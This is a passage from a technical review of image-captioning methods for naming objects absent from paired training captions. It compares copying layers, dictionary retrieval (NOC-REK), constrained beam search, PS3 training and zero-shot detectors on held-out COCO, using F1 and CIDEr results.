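Suppose the switch is at 0.8 when the captioner is generating a noun for the cat photograph. The generator gives "chair" a probability of 0.30 and "suitcase" 0.01, while the copying layer gives them 0.05 and 0.50. The mixture is then 0.10 for "chair" and about 0.40 for "suitcase". For a word like "laying", the switch might drop to 0.1, so the word would depend mainly on the generator. The switch values that Li and colleagues plotted follow this pattern, with copying dominant for words such as "tennis", "ball" and "racket".

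They also added a coverage loss to encourage the captioner to mention more of the objects. For each object o, it adds up the copying scores over the whole sentence, weighted by the switch:

S(o) = sigmoid(Σₜ pₜ cₜ(o))

coverage loss = −Σₒ log S(o), where o runs over the objects in the human caption.

If the weighted scores for an object add up to 0, S is 0.5 and the object adds 0.69 to the loss. If they add up to 3, S is 0.95 and the object adds only 0.05. Li and colleagues cite object hallucination as one reason for the coverage loss, but its formula has no term for absent objects. It directly rewards mentioning objects that are present, while the penalty for false mentions comes from the ordinary caption loss.

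The coverage loss had a small effect, raising LSTM-P's score from 60.0 to 60.9 and its out-of-domain CIDEr from 88.0 to 88.3. The gain over LSTM-C was larger but varied widely by object. F1 rose from 27.8 to 51.5 for microwaves and from 44.8 to 62.6 for suitcases, but fell from 70.3 to 47.1 for rackets.

### Copying still benefits from text

A copying captioner has to judge whether a word fits the sentence, and it learns much of this judgment from text. For held-out COCO, both teams pretrained their decoders on all the MSCOCO captions, including those about the eight withheld objects.

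Extra training text made a large difference in tests on 634 ImageNet objects outside MSCOCO. When trained only on MSCOCO captions, LSTM-P named the right object in 11.91% of images. Adding text from Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, raised this to 44.63%. For LSTM-C, the same addition raised it from 11.83% to 31.11%.

LSTM-P named 90% of the objects at least once even without the extra text. The classifier could therefore get almost any name into some caption, but the decoder rarely used a name unless it had been trained on text about the object. Feng and colleagues' revision system, which uses no sentences about the new objects, named the right object in 16.34% of images.

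### Looking up a region in a dictionary

A detector with a fixed list of labels needs more labelled photographs and more training for each new object. NOC-REK, a captioner by Vo and colleagues, instead compares parts of the image with dictionary definitions.

The system takes the definition of each object name from Wiktionary. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each definition into a vector of 768 numbers. A transformer, an attention-based network, turns each image region into a vector of the same length. For each region, the system retrieves the word whose definition vector has the highest cosine similarity to the region's vector. It keeps the five best words for the whole image and passes them, with the regions, to the same transformer, which writes the caption.

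BERT stays fixed during training, and only the image side learns to match it. Adding a new object therefore requires a new dictionary entry but no retraining. The dictionary had 73 entries in training, for the 72 familiar MSCOCO categories and "no object", and 601 at test time. This works if the transformer can use what it learned from giraffes, horses and their definitions to place a region showing a zebra near the definition of "zebra".

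The object names used in training come in no particular order, so the system has to match them to regions. It searches for the pairing with the highest total similarity, then adjusts the region vectors to bring each pair closer. Many regions have no matching object, and the system would normally learn to give them the "no object" label. In 15% of these cases, the team replaced that label with a random dictionary word so that the system would not learn to reject everything outside the familiar categories.

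The retrieved words don't all have to be right. For a photograph of animals lying down, the five retrieved words were "yak", "zebra", "rock", "ground" and "horse", and the caption was "A zebra and other animals laying on the ground."

### What the reward and the dictionary contributed

NOC-REK trains in two stages. The first uses cross-entropy loss and reached an F1 of 67.7. The second rewards each generated caption with its CIDEr score plus 0.3 times a bonus for mentioning retrieved words, and it raised F1 to 76.3. Vo and colleagues didn't test the bonus without the CIDEr reward, so the 8.6-point gain can't be credited to the bonus alone.

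Most of the gain came from objects that people often leave out of captions. F1 rose from 39.3 to 59.4 for bottles and from 47.4 to 67.8 for couches, but only from 85.8 to 87.2 for zebras. We would expect this if the second stage mainly made the captioner mention more of the objects it had retrieved. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the object is in the picture, so it could also encourage hallucination when retrieval fails.

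The team then removed dictionary entries without retraining and measured CIDEr on the *nocaps* validation images.

| Dictionary | In-domain images | Out-of-domain images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 104.7 | 100.7 | 100.9 |
| 25% removed at random | 90.9 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| 50% removed at random | 87.8 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| 75% removed at random | 86.4 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| MSCOCO objects removed | 86.3 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
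| Objects outside MSCOCO removed | 88.0 | 77.2 | 82.4 |

A smaller dictionary gives worse captions, but the drop isn't proportional to the number of entries removed. Removing the first quarter of the entries lowered the score by 15 points, and removing another half lowered it by less than three more. Removing the objects outside MSCOCO also lowered the score on in-domain images by almost 17 points, even though those images don't show the removed objects. Most of the lower scores are close to those of the first-stage model with its full dictionary (88.3, 79.0 and 82.9), so the reduced-dictionary tests may have used that model. If so, the missing words would account for much less of the drop.

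The sample captions are easier to interpret. With the full dictionary, one caption described a woman in a chair holding an accordion. Removing the objects outside MSCOCO from the dictionary changed the accordion to a keyboard, a substitution error. For another image, removing the MSCOCO objects dropped the surfboard from "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", which is only an omission.

### Which system did best on which object?

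The first five systems in the table used VGG-16 and no beam search. NOC-REK used a newer design and constrained beam search, so its lead doesn't come from the dictionary alone.

| Captioner | Average F1 | Bottle | Couch | Microwave | Racket | Zebra | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Baby Talk | 48.5 | 7.1 | 34.4 | 61.9 | 20.2 | 88.5 | 22.8 |
| LSTM-C | 55.7 | 29.7 | 38.8 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 91.4 | 23.0 |
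| Decoupled Novel Object Captioner | 57.9 | 33.0 | 54.0 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 84.6 | 21.6 |
| LSTM-P | 60.9 | 28.7 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| Cascaded Revision Network | 64.1 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 21.3 |
| NOC-REK | 76.3 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 73.4 | 81.1 | 87.2 | 32.8 |

LSTM-P and the Cascaded Revision Network had slightly higher F1 scores than a fully trained LRCN, which scored about 60. NOC-REK also beat a fully trained Up-Down captioner, which scored 69.0. A recogniser can therefore make up for the missing captions, at least by this measure.

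The results for individual objects are more informative than the average. All six systems do well on zebras, but LSTM-C does poorly on couches and microwaves. Yao and colleagues explain that its classifier has trouble telling a couch from a bed and a microwave from an oven.

### When the detector is wrong

All these captioners depend on the recogniser for the new name, so its mistakes can become hallucinations. *Neural Baby Talk* gives a clear, if artificial, example by running the same captioner with different detectors on a picture of a teddy bear at a table. With a detector that could recognise only people and sandwiches, the captioner produced "A person is sitting at a table with a sandwich." With the full MSCOCO detector, it correctly mentioned a teddy bear.

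Biten and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much hallucination comes from a detector's errors. They tested their captioners with added object labels twice, first with the detector's labels and then with the correct ones, and compared how much the captioners hallucinated.

| Captioner | CHAIRs, detector's labels | CHAIRs, correct labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down with labels | 6.4 | 4.5 | 30% |
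| Up-Down with labels and updated replacements | 5.9 | 3.6 | 39% |
| AoA with labels | 7.1 | 4.4 | 38% |
| AoA with labels and updated replacements | 6.2 | 2.7 | 56% |

Up-Down's CHAIRs without any labels was 10.1%, so even an imperfect detector prevented more false mentions than it caused. But in the versions trained to rely more on the labels, a larger share of the remaining errors came from the detector, so a better detector would help them most.

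The correct labels may make the detector look worse than it is. They come from the same MSCOCO annotations that CHAIR uses to determine which objects are present. The captioners also trained only on correct labels, so they could not learn when a label might be wrong.

Detection errors can have little effect on standard caption scores. When Neural Baby Talk received perfect boxes and labels on the Karpathy split, its CIDEr rose only from 107.2 to 108.9. The gain was larger on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, where CIDEr rose from 57.5 to 64.8.

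None of these measurements involves withheld objects. The false "bench" that Rohrbach and colleagues report from Neural Baby Talk may not have come from the detector, because the decoder can also write "bench" as an ordinary word. On held-out COCO the decoder can't write "zebra" that way, so every false "zebra" would have to come from a wrong detector label. Reporting precision separately would show how often this happens, but the papers on these systems report only F1.

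The word-similarity check of Feng and colleagues stops the detector's label "person" from replacing "kitchen", but it would probably let "couch" replace "bed" or "zebra" replace "horse", because those words have similar vectors. Objects that look alike often have names that people use in similar ways, so the check is likely to be weakest on the pairs that detectors confuse most.

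## Does forcing the word into the caption work?

The slot-filling and copying systems needed specially built captioners. Constrained beam search works with an ordinary captioner and changes only the decoding, so that every caption it returns contains the required words. This gets "zebra" into the caption, but it doesn't teach the captioner when the word belongs there. A later method, PS3, trains the captioner on captions produced this way. PS3's captions score higher, although some systems that force words at decoding name the withheld objects more often.

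### How the search keeps an improbable word

*Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* first rules out two simpler ideas. One is to run ordinary beam search and discard the finished captions that lack "zebra", but captions with such an improbable word would rarely remain in the beam until the end. The other is to reject every partial caption that lacks the word, but this fails at the first step, when a caption can't yet contain all its required words.

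The method tracks which required words have appeared using a finite state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each word is added to the caption. Two required words need four states: neither has appeared, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. The last is the accepting state.

Each state has its own beam. At every step, the search extends all the partial captions by one word, uses the automaton to assign each result to a state, and keeps the b most probable captions in each state. The candidates for state s are

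E(s) = {(y, w) : y is in the beam of some state s′, and δ(s′, w) = s},

where y is a partial caption, w is the next word, and δ(s′, w) is the state that w leads to from s′. The search returns the most probable finished caption in an accepting state.

Suppose the required words are "zebra" and "grass", each beam holds one caption, and every caption starts with "a" and ends after four words. The probabilities here are invented.

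| Words so far | Neither word | "zebra" only | "grass" only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a giraffe (0.60) | a zebra (0.02) | a grass (0.01) | empty |
| 3 | a giraffe on (0.30) | a zebra on (0.010) | a grass field (0.006) | a zebra grass (0.00002) |
| 4 | a giraffe on dirt (0.03) | a zebra on dirt (0.001) | a giraffe on grass (0.12) | a zebra on grass (0.004) |

After two words, "a giraffe" is 30 times as probable as "a zebra", so an ordinary beam of one would keep only the giraffe caption. Here the two captions are in different beams, so the search keeps both. At the fourth word, "a zebra on" becomes "a zebra on grass" and moves to the last column, where it replaces the clumsy "a zebra grass". The search returns this caption, even though "a giraffe on grass" is still 30 times as probable.

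### The cost of each extra word

Every required word doubles the number of states, because each combination of words needs its own beam. Four words need 2⁴ = 16 states, so with a beam of 5 the search extends up to 80 partial captions at every step. Alternative forms of a word, such as "zebra" and "zebras", add no states because either form leads to the same one. The 2016 implementation allowed at most four words and could caption 40,000 images in well under an hour.

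Translation researchers found versions that need less computation. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) compares three methods. Constrained beam search requires computation proportional to 2^C, where C is the number of required words. Grid beam search groups partial sentences by how many required words they contain, regardless of which ones, so it needs only C + 1 beams. The paper's own method divides one beam of fixed size among those groups. Its computation doesn't grow with C, but quality suffers when the beam is small compared with C.

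### What do fixed word embeddings add?

The search can only force a word that the captioner can read and score. Like the Novel Object Captioner, the 2016 method uses GloVe vectors for both and keeps them fixed during training. It can then add "zebra" by appending the word's vector, without retraining. The GloVe collection has vectors for 1.9 million words.

Anderson and colleagues combined GloVe with a second set of vectors, learned from the grammatical relations between words. When they forced correct labels into captions from Up-Down, CIDEr on out-of-domain images was 80.2 with GloVe alone, 79.5 with the grammatical vectors alone and 84.1 with both. Without forcing, F1 stayed at 0.0 in all three cases, so the vectors help the captioner write a fluent sentence around a new word but don't make it use the word.

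A test on *nocaps* suggests that forcing contributes more than the word vectors do. Agrawal and colleagues forced detected objects into Up-Down captions using word vectors learned only from MSCOCO captions, with random vectors for words missing from those captions. Out-of-domain CIDEr still rose from 31.3 to 66.4. Adding ELMo, a language model pretrained on much more text, raised it only to 71.7. However, many *nocaps* object names occasionally occur in MSCOCO captions, so not all of the object vectors were random.

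### Forcing one to four words

The 2016 experiments used LRCN and took the required words from the Deep Compositional Captioner's image classifier. In each row below, the caption had to include the classifier's top n predictions, where n is the number shown.

| Required words | Held-out F1 | Out-of-domain CIDEr | In-domain CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 57.7 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
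| 2 | 38.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 48.4 | 77.5 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| none, trained on all captions | 59.4 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

With four words, LRCN came close to the F1 of its fully trained version. It also beat the Deep Compositional Captioner, which had an F1 of 39.8 and a CIDEr of 59.1 with the same classifier. But out-of-domain CIDEr barely improved after the second word, while captions of in-domain images got steadily worse. The fourth word raised F1 by 5.6 points and out-of-domain CIDEr by only 0.4, and it lowered in-domain CIDEr by 4.1.

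Requiring two words left 36% of LRCN's captions unchanged, so it would often have used those words anyway. Only 3% were unchanged when four words were required.

### Turning forced captions into training data

Forcing leaves the captioner itself unchanged, so it needs the classifier's help again for the next zebra. Anderson and colleagues wanted the captioner to learn the word. They treat an image's labels as a caption with most of its words missing, and call their method partially-specified sequence supervision, or PS3. It repeats two steps:

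1. For each labelled image without a caption, use constrained beam search and the current captioner to find a probable caption that contains the labels.
2. Train the captioner on these completed captions together with the human ones, then return to step 1.

For a photograph labelled "zebra", "grass" and "standing", the first step might produce "a zebra standing in the grass". The second step treats that sentence as the correct caption, so training raises the score of "zebra" at its position in the sentence instead of lowering it.

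The captioner first trains on the reduced captions in the ordinary way, since it has to write reasonable sentences before it can complete any. After that, each batch of 100 examples is half human captions and half labelled images whose captions it has to complete. This stage took about eight hours on two graphics cards.

### The "two of three labels" rule

The labels come from a list of 471 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and an image has 12 of them on average. A short caption can't include them all, so PS3 picks three at random each time it uses an image and requires the caption to include at least two of the three. Any word with the same stem counts, so "bikes" and "biking" both satisfy the label "bike".

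The rule allows for labels that mean the same thing, because a caption that had to include both "bike" and "bicycle" would probably be clumsy. The automaton has eight states, one for each combination of the three labels, and four of them are accepting. With a beam of 5, completing one caption takes about as much computation as decoding 40 separate sentences. Anderson and colleagues briefly tried drawing two or four labels and requiring more or fewer of them, and got slightly worse results.

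### Training compared with forcing

Anderson and colleagues tested the same Up-Down captioner with and without PS3 training, and with and without forced words at decoding. They used the same two-of-three rule throughout. The scores are for the tuning half of held-out COCO.

| Training | Words forced at decoding | Held-out F1 | Out-of-domain CIDEr | In-domain CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced captions | none | 0.0 | 69.5 | 108.6 |
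| Reduced captions | predicted labels | 26.9 | 74.8 | 102.4 |
| Reduced captions | correct labels | 30.4 | 82.5 | 109.7 |
| Reduced captions and PS3 | none | 63.4 | 94.3 | 101.2 |
| Reduced captions and PS3 | predicted labels | 62.4 | 92.5 | 99.5 |
| Reduced captions and PS3 | correct labels | 65.0 | 95.5 | 106.6 |
| All captions | none | 69.0 | 111.5 | 109.5 |

PS3 training did far better than forcing predicted labels into the caption at decoding, and also forcing them when decoding with the PS3-trained captioner made the captions slightly worse. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the captioner had already learned all the information the labels could provide.

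PS3 reached 92% of the fully trained captioner's F1 but recovered only 59% of the CIDEr points lost by withholding the captions. A captioner can learn from labels which object to name, but labels contain much less about what people usually say about that object, and the captioner has to fill in the rest of each training caption itself.

### Why did correct labels give an F1 of only 30.4?

Even when a captioner is forced to use correct labels, the two-of-three rule lets it leave out many withheld objects. If "zebra" is one of an image's 12 labels and the search draws three at random, it has only a 25% chance of being drawn. Even if it is drawn, the caption can satisfy the rule with the other two labels.

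A separate test by Anderson and colleagues supports this explanation. With correct labels, F1 was 31.3 when the caption had to include two of the three labels and 45.8 when it had to include all three. A correct label can't cause a false positive, so precision should be close to 100%. Recall R then follows from F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives roughly 19% and 30%. The 30% is near the 25% chance of drawing the withheld word, and the drop to 19% suggests that the word was missing from more than a third of the captions that could omit it.

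LRCN reached an F1 of 54.0 because its captions had to include all four of the classifier's top predictions. A zebra in the middle of a photograph will usually be among those four, so the caption has to mention it. Up-Down is the stronger captioner, but under the looser rule its F1 with predicted labels was about the same as LRCN's with a single required word.

PS3 uses the same random draw, but this doesn't harm its results. It makes new draws for each image during training, and there are many zebra photographs, so "zebra" is drawn often enough for the captioner to learn it. The trained captioner then needs no draw at test time.

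The comparison therefore shows that PS3 beats this particular way of forcing words, but choosing the words better narrows or reverses the gap. On the test half, Neural Baby Talk with forced words had a higher F1 than PS3 (70.3 vs. 63.0) but a lower CIDEr (86.0 vs. 94.5).

### Choosing which words to force

Cagrandi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Select*, trained a separate network to make this choice. For each detected object, the network takes the position and size of the bounding box and the detector's confidence, and predicts whether any human caption would mention the object. It also compares objects of the same class, which helps when a picture shows several. It never receives the class name, so what it learns about large, central giraffes can apply to zebras.

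The table gives their results after cross-entropy training, on the test half of held-out COCO.

| Forced words | Held-out F1 | Out-of-domain CIDEr | In-domain CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 68.5 | 108.9 |
| top detection | 60.1 | 75.9 | 97.4 |
| top two detections | 68.1 | 68.7 | 81.9 |
| top three detections | 66.0 | 56.9 | 69.9 |
| chosen by the network | 75.0 | 78.2 | 97.0 |
| taken from the human captions | 76.0 | 84.0 | 107.0 |

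Forcing the top three detections into the caption gave a higher F1 than PS3, but the captions scored worse than if the captioner had never named a withheld object. Detectors find many things that people don't mention, and the search must still include them. The selection network came within a point of the F1 achieved with words taken from the human captions.

Cagrandi and colleagues then also used constrained search during CIDEr training, so that the captioner would learn to fit required words into its captions. Compared with ordinary CIDEr training, this raised in-domain CIDEr from 109.2 to 115.3 and out-of-domain CIDEr from 87.7 to 88.5. F1 barely changed, since it depends mainly on which words the search forces into the caption.

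Other systems also gained F1 from forcing without writing better captions. *ECOL-R* reports that constrained beam search raised its captioner's F1 from 66.3 to 71.8, while out-of-domain CIDEr went from 99.2 to 99.1. For FDM-net, an earlier captioner trained with extra images of the withheld objects, F1 rose from 64.7 to 85.7 and CIDEr rose by only half a point. With forcing, FDM-net's F1 is well above that of Up-Down trained on all the captions, but its CIDEr of 85.3 is far below Up-Down's 111.5.

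### The cost on familiar images

PS3 lowered Up-Down's in-domain CIDEr from 108.6 to 101.2. Adding the fixed word vectors alone, before any training on labels, lowered it to 104.0. The vectors may therefore account for about 4.6 of the 7.4 points lost, though this estimate is rough because PS3 later adjusts the vectors slightly.

CIDEr also fell in a trial with new animals. Anderson and colleagues trained Up-Down on MSCOCO captions plus labelled photographs of 25 kinds of animal from Open Images, a larger collection. This model scored 103.5 on the Karpathy validation images, compared with 112.3 for a version trained on MSCOCO alone.

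Forcing words at decoding can cause a larger drop in scores. When Agrawal and colleagues forced Open Images detections into Up-Down's captions, CIDEr on ordinary MSCOCO images fell from 116.2 to 97.7. Poorly chosen labels probably explain much of this drop. Anderson and colleagues got an in-domain CIDEr of 102.4 when they forced predicted labels and 109.7 when they forced correct ones. But the correct labels came from human captions, so forcing them also favored words that raise CIDEr.

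### When the label is wrong

Constrained beam search can force a false detection into the caption, whereas an ordinary captioner can ignore it. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, Up-Down correctly described a beach with chairs and umbrellas. With detected objects forced in, the caption became "A beach with chairs and umbrellas and kites." When the team supplied correct labels, the caption no longer mentioned kites. The two-of-three rule offers some protection, because it lets a caption leave out one false label, but not two.

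Correct labels can also produce false captions. For a photograph of a man in a red hat holding a gun, Up-Down generated a caption that had him holding a baseball bat. Forcing "hat" and "rifle" into the caption produced "A man in a red hat holding a baseball rifle." The language prior had already supplied "baseball", and the search put the required word after it.

Two labels for the same object cause a similar problem. One forced caption describes a "green bus truck", and another describes a marine mammal sitting on a dolphin. Agrawal and colleagues reduced such errors by removing overlapping detections, along with 39 labels that were too broad, were too rare or named only parts of things. Without this filtering, CIDEr on *nocaps* was about 8 points lower, and most of the drop came from keeping the 39 labels.

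The 2016 paper also forced the correct category name into captions for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. This sometimes went wrong when the name had more than one meaning. A photograph of an insect labelled "cricket" was captioned "A bird standing on top of a cricket field." One of an electric ray, also called a torpedo, was captioned as a torpedo beside a dog. Human judges still preferred the forced caption in 39% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 13%. In another 42%, they found both equally poor.

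Forcing words into the output is safer when those words are certain to be right. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses constrained beam search with language models that add labels to a sentence. The output has to repeat the input's words, which stops the model from adding words other than the labels. Those required words come from the input sentence, whereas a captioner's usually come from a detector that can be wrong.

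## How much had the models already been told about the "unseen" objects?

On held-out COCO, "unseen" means only that no caption paired with a training photograph mentioned the object. Every method that got "zebra" into a caption took the word from another source, such as word vectors, labelled photographs, a detector or a dictionary. Most of the methods had plenty of other information about all eight objects, but not all had the same information, so their scores are hard to compare.

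### Six levels of prior information

From least to most, a method may have:

1. Nothing, meaning no text, label or picture of the object.
2. The object's name in text, through word vectors, ordinary sentences or a dictionary definition. Demirel and colleagues aimed for this level.
3. Labelled images, which teach a classifier to recognise the object. The Deep Compositional Captioner, the Novel Object Captioner, LSTM-C, LSTM-P and PS3 all had these, as did the first system to use constrained beam search.
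4. A trained detector, which can also locate the object. Neural Baby Talk, the Decoupled Novel Object Captioner and the Cascaded Revision Network used one.
5. A few captioned examples. Venugopalan and colleagues cite an earlier system that learned words such as "quidditch" and "samisen" this way. The split rules this out for its eight objects.
6. Captions from the web, which may include thousands of captioned pictures of the object.

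Two methods are hard to classify. Tanaka and Harada's vocabulary expansion needs only a few photographs with boxes drawn around the object, which is less than a detector needs, but its main results also rely on correct tags for every test image, which no real detector could supply. The captioner of Mogadala and colleagues adds a knowledge base to its labelled images. For one bus photograph, its three predicted labels were "Bus", "Public_Transport" and "Transit_Bus", so the captioner already had the object's name from the recogniser.

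Every method that names the objects has some prior information about them. Even the ordinary captioners that score 0 usually start from an image network trained on ImageNet, whose standard 1,000 classes include zebras, pizzas and microwaves. These captioners have visual features that help distinguish a zebra, but they haven't learned to connect those features to the word "zebra".

### The withheld captions came back as labels and text

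Yao and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on MSCOCO photographs of the eight objects and their language models on all the MSCOCO captions. Venugopalan and colleagues did the same for their main results.

The image labels also came from captions. Venugopalan and colleagues labelled each MSCOCO photograph with all the words in its five captions, except very common ones such as "the". If a withheld caption was "Two zebras grazing in a grassy field", the image network would be trained on the photograph with labels such as "zebras", "grazing", "grassy" and "field", and the language model would be trained on the whole sentence without the photograph. Only the pairing of the photograph with the whole sentence was missing from training.

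PS3 benefited from the same kind of labels. Anderson and colleagues point out that labels taken from captions contain no false positives, because people chose to mention every one of them. An object detector can't identify which objects people would mention, so forcing its top three into captions badly lowered caption quality, a problem PS3 largely avoided.

Venugopalan and colleagues measured how much the MSCOCO material helped. With a beam of 1, their captioner's F1 rose from 36.50 with outside images and text to 41.74 with MSCOCO photographs, and to 50.51 with the MSCOCO captions as well. About 14 points came from using images and sentences from the same collection as the test, and the sentences contributed more than the images.

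The Deep Compositional Captioner gained about as much from the images but nothing from the text. When its photographs came from ImageNet, captions from other collections gave it a slightly higher F1 than the MSCOCO captions did. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the extra images and text are unlikely to resemble the paired data so closely, so the results with outside sources better indicate how these two methods would handle a really new object.

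Hendricks and colleagues also tested their method on YouTube clips, withholding the captions that mentioned zebras, hamsters, broccoli or turtles. Copying weights from similar words gave an F1 of 6.0. Adding labelled ImageNet videos raised the score to 22.2, but it stayed at 0 when they added the videos without copying weights, so the captioner needed both the labelled examples and a way to connect them to its sentences.

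### The methods compared

The table gives each method's average held-out F1, its CIDEr on out-of-domain images where available, and the information available to it about the eight objects. ANOC is a 2021 captioner that Vo and colleagues include in their comparison. It combines a detector with data on human attention.

| Method | F1 | CIDEr | Information about the eight objects |
|---|---|---|---|
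| Neural Baby Talk with a zero-shot detector | 29.8 | – | names, through word vectors |
| Deep Compositional Captioner | 39.8 | 59.1 | labelled images, MSCOCO captions as text |
| Neural Baby Talk, VGG-16 | 48.5 | 77.0 | detector, word vectors |
| Novel Object Captioner | 48.8 | – | labelled images, MSCOCO captions as text |
| LRCN with four forced words | 54.0 | 77.9 | labelled images, word vectors |
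| Knowledge-guided captioner (Mogadala) | 54.5 | – | labelled images, knowledge base |
| LSTM-C | 55.7 | – | labelled images, MSCOCO captions as text |
| Decoupled Novel Object Captioner | 57.9 | – | detector |
| LSTM-P | 60.9 | 88.3 | labelled images, MSCOCO captions as text |
| PS3 | 63.0 | 94.5 | caption words as image labels, word vectors |
| Cascaded Revision Network | 64.1 | – | detector, word vectors |
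| ANOC | 64.3 | 94.7 | detector, human attention data |
| Neural Baby Talk, ResNet-101, with forced words | 70.3 | 86.0 | detector, word vectors |
| Up-Down with words chosen by a selection network | 75.0 | 78.2 | detector |
| NOC-REK | 76.3 | 113.4 | dictionary definitions, probably a detector |
| FDM-net with forced words | 85.7 | 85.3 | extra images of the objects |
| Up-Down trained on all captions | 69.0 | 111.5 | everything, including paired captions |

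The first row isn't strictly comparable with the rest, because its F1 is based on object labels instead of captions. The first and last rows also use the tuning half of the data.

The table lists the Novel Object Captioner at 48.8, although other papers give 49.1 or 51.8. The 48.8 is the average of the eight scores that Venugopalan and colleagues report for individual objects. They also give an average of 49.14 in two tables, and later papers repeat this as 49.1 beside a racket score of 68.1. But with the other seven scores unchanged, an average of 49.14 would require a racket score of 58.1. Most likely, the 49.14 came from a slightly different set of captions, and someone mistyped 58.1 as 68.1. The 51.8 comes from Yao and colleagues, who built their own version of the captioner with a different word representation. Its couch score was 43.82 instead of 25.55, so it is really a different model.

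NOC-REK's CIDEr of 113.4 is the average of the scores that Vo and colleagues list for the eight withheld objects, which matches how other papers calculate out-of-domain CIDEr. Vo and colleagues themselves report 138.4, although only bottles score above that, at 141.1. The higher figure may include images without any withheld objects.

### Had NOC-REK's detector learned the eight objects?

NOC-REK can name an object from its dictionary definition, which is more impressive if no part of the system has learned from labelled pictures of that object. Vo and colleagues kept the eight objects out of the training dictionary and avoided pretraining on image-text pairs.

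It is less clear whether the detector, which supplies the image regions that NOC-REK matches to definitions, was trained on the eight withheld categories. Vo and colleagues say only that it was trained on the COCO dataset, and they don't mention removing those categories. They do say that the object tags used in training covered only familiar objects, but they could have filtered the tags without changing the detector.

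NOC-REK probably used a detector trained on all 80 categories. At test time it receives the detector's regions but not its labels, so the detector can't pass on the word "zebra". But a detector that has learned to separate zebras from giraffes gives the two animals more distinct visual features, which makes it easier to match a region to the right definition. Retraining the detector without the eight withheld categories would show how much the dictionary achieves without that help.

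### Why can a higher F1 come with worse captions?

Four methods in the table have a higher F1 than the Up-Down captioner trained on all the captions. Three of them have CIDEr scores between 78.2 and 86.0, compared with 111.5 for Up-Down. These three name the eight objects more often than a captioner that learned from thousands of captions about them, but their captions are much less like human-written captions.

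A fully trained captioner also learns when people leave an object out, but F1 penalises it for omitting an object that even one reference caption mentions. A system that inserts the word "bottle" whenever its detector finds one avoids that penalty, even if the sentence becomes awkward. Beyond a certain level, F1 rewards mentioning objects that most people would omit.

NOC-REK is the exception, since its CIDEr of 113.4 is slightly above Up-Down's. But it used a newer network and trained directly on CIDEr, while the Up-Down scores come from cross-entropy training. Before the CIDEr stage, NOC-REK's scores on the eight objects averaged 79.0, well below the 94.5 of PS3. A fair test would compare NOC-REK with a version of itself trained on all the captions, but Vo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

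### Withholding the objects from the detector too

Demirel and colleagues objected that earlier methods solved only half of the problem, because they still needed labelled pictures of every "new" object. They removed all images containing the eight objects from the training data for both the detector and the captioner, so the detector had to find zebras, for example, without any labelled examples.

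They started with YOLO, a detector that divides an image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts the objects in each cell. An ordinary YOLO detector has one output for each class it was trained on, so it has no output for "zebra". Demirel and colleagues changed each cell's output to a vector Ω and gave every class a vector Ψ. The score for class c is the cosine similarity between them:

f(c) = (Ω · Ψ(c)) / (‖Ω‖ ‖Ψ(c)‖)

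The class vectors, called class-similarity embeddings, list how similar each class name is to the names of the training classes, based on their word2vec vectors. The list for "zebra" would have high numbers for "giraffe" and "horse" and a low one for "oven".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only training classes are giraffe, horse and oven, and that the vector for "zebra" is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and the vector for "microwave" is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). If the detector outputs (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) for a cell, "zebra" scores 0.99 and "microwave" scores 0.24. The detector was never trained on a zebra label, but it has learned what giraffes and horses look like, and the word vectors place zebras near both.

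This works fairly well when the detector has to choose only among the eight new classes. On images that contained no familiar objects, its mean average precision was 31.4%. (Average precision measures how reliably a detector finds and labels one class, and the mean is taken over classes.) When the familiar classes were also available, the figure for the new classes fell to 0.3%, with a score of 0 for every new class except couches. The detector had been trained to give familiar classes high scores, so it would usually score a zebra higher as a giraffe than as a zebra. Ordinary captioners make the same substitution error.

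Demirel and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the scores of the new classes by a number α. They couldn't tune α on the eight withheld objects, so they froze the detector and treated eight of the 72 familiar classes as new. They set the similarities for those classes to zero and trained α to make the two groups' scores comparable. At test time, they applied α to the withheld classes.

Score scaling makes the detector better at recognizing new objects but worse at recognizing familiar ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a zebra scores 0.70 as a giraffe and 0.60 as a zebra. An α of 1.25 raises the zebra score to 0.75, which corrects the error. But if a real giraffe scores 0.80 as a giraffe and 0.66 as a zebra, the same α raises its zebra score to 0.825, and the detector now labels the giraffe a zebra.

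| Detector, all classes available | New classes | Familiar classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 0.3% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| With scaling | 7.3% | 19.2% | 10.6% |

The team then used the scaled detector to fill the slots in Neural Baby Talk's sentences. This raised average F1 from 0 to 29.8 and METEOR from 18.2 to 21.9, compared with a detector limited to familiar classes. The baseline captioned one image "a piece of cake on a white plate", and the new system correctly replaced "cake" with "pizza".

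Two objects account for most of this success. F1 was 75.4 for zebras and 75.2 for buses, and the bus score was about the same as in systems with fully trained detectors. The other six objects averaged 14.6, with suitcases at 0.6, bottles at 2.4 and rackets at 3.6. Word similarity seems to be enough for a large object that looks like the objects most closely related to it. It helps much less with a suitcase, because a model can learn little about a suitcase's shape from the words that appear near "suitcase".

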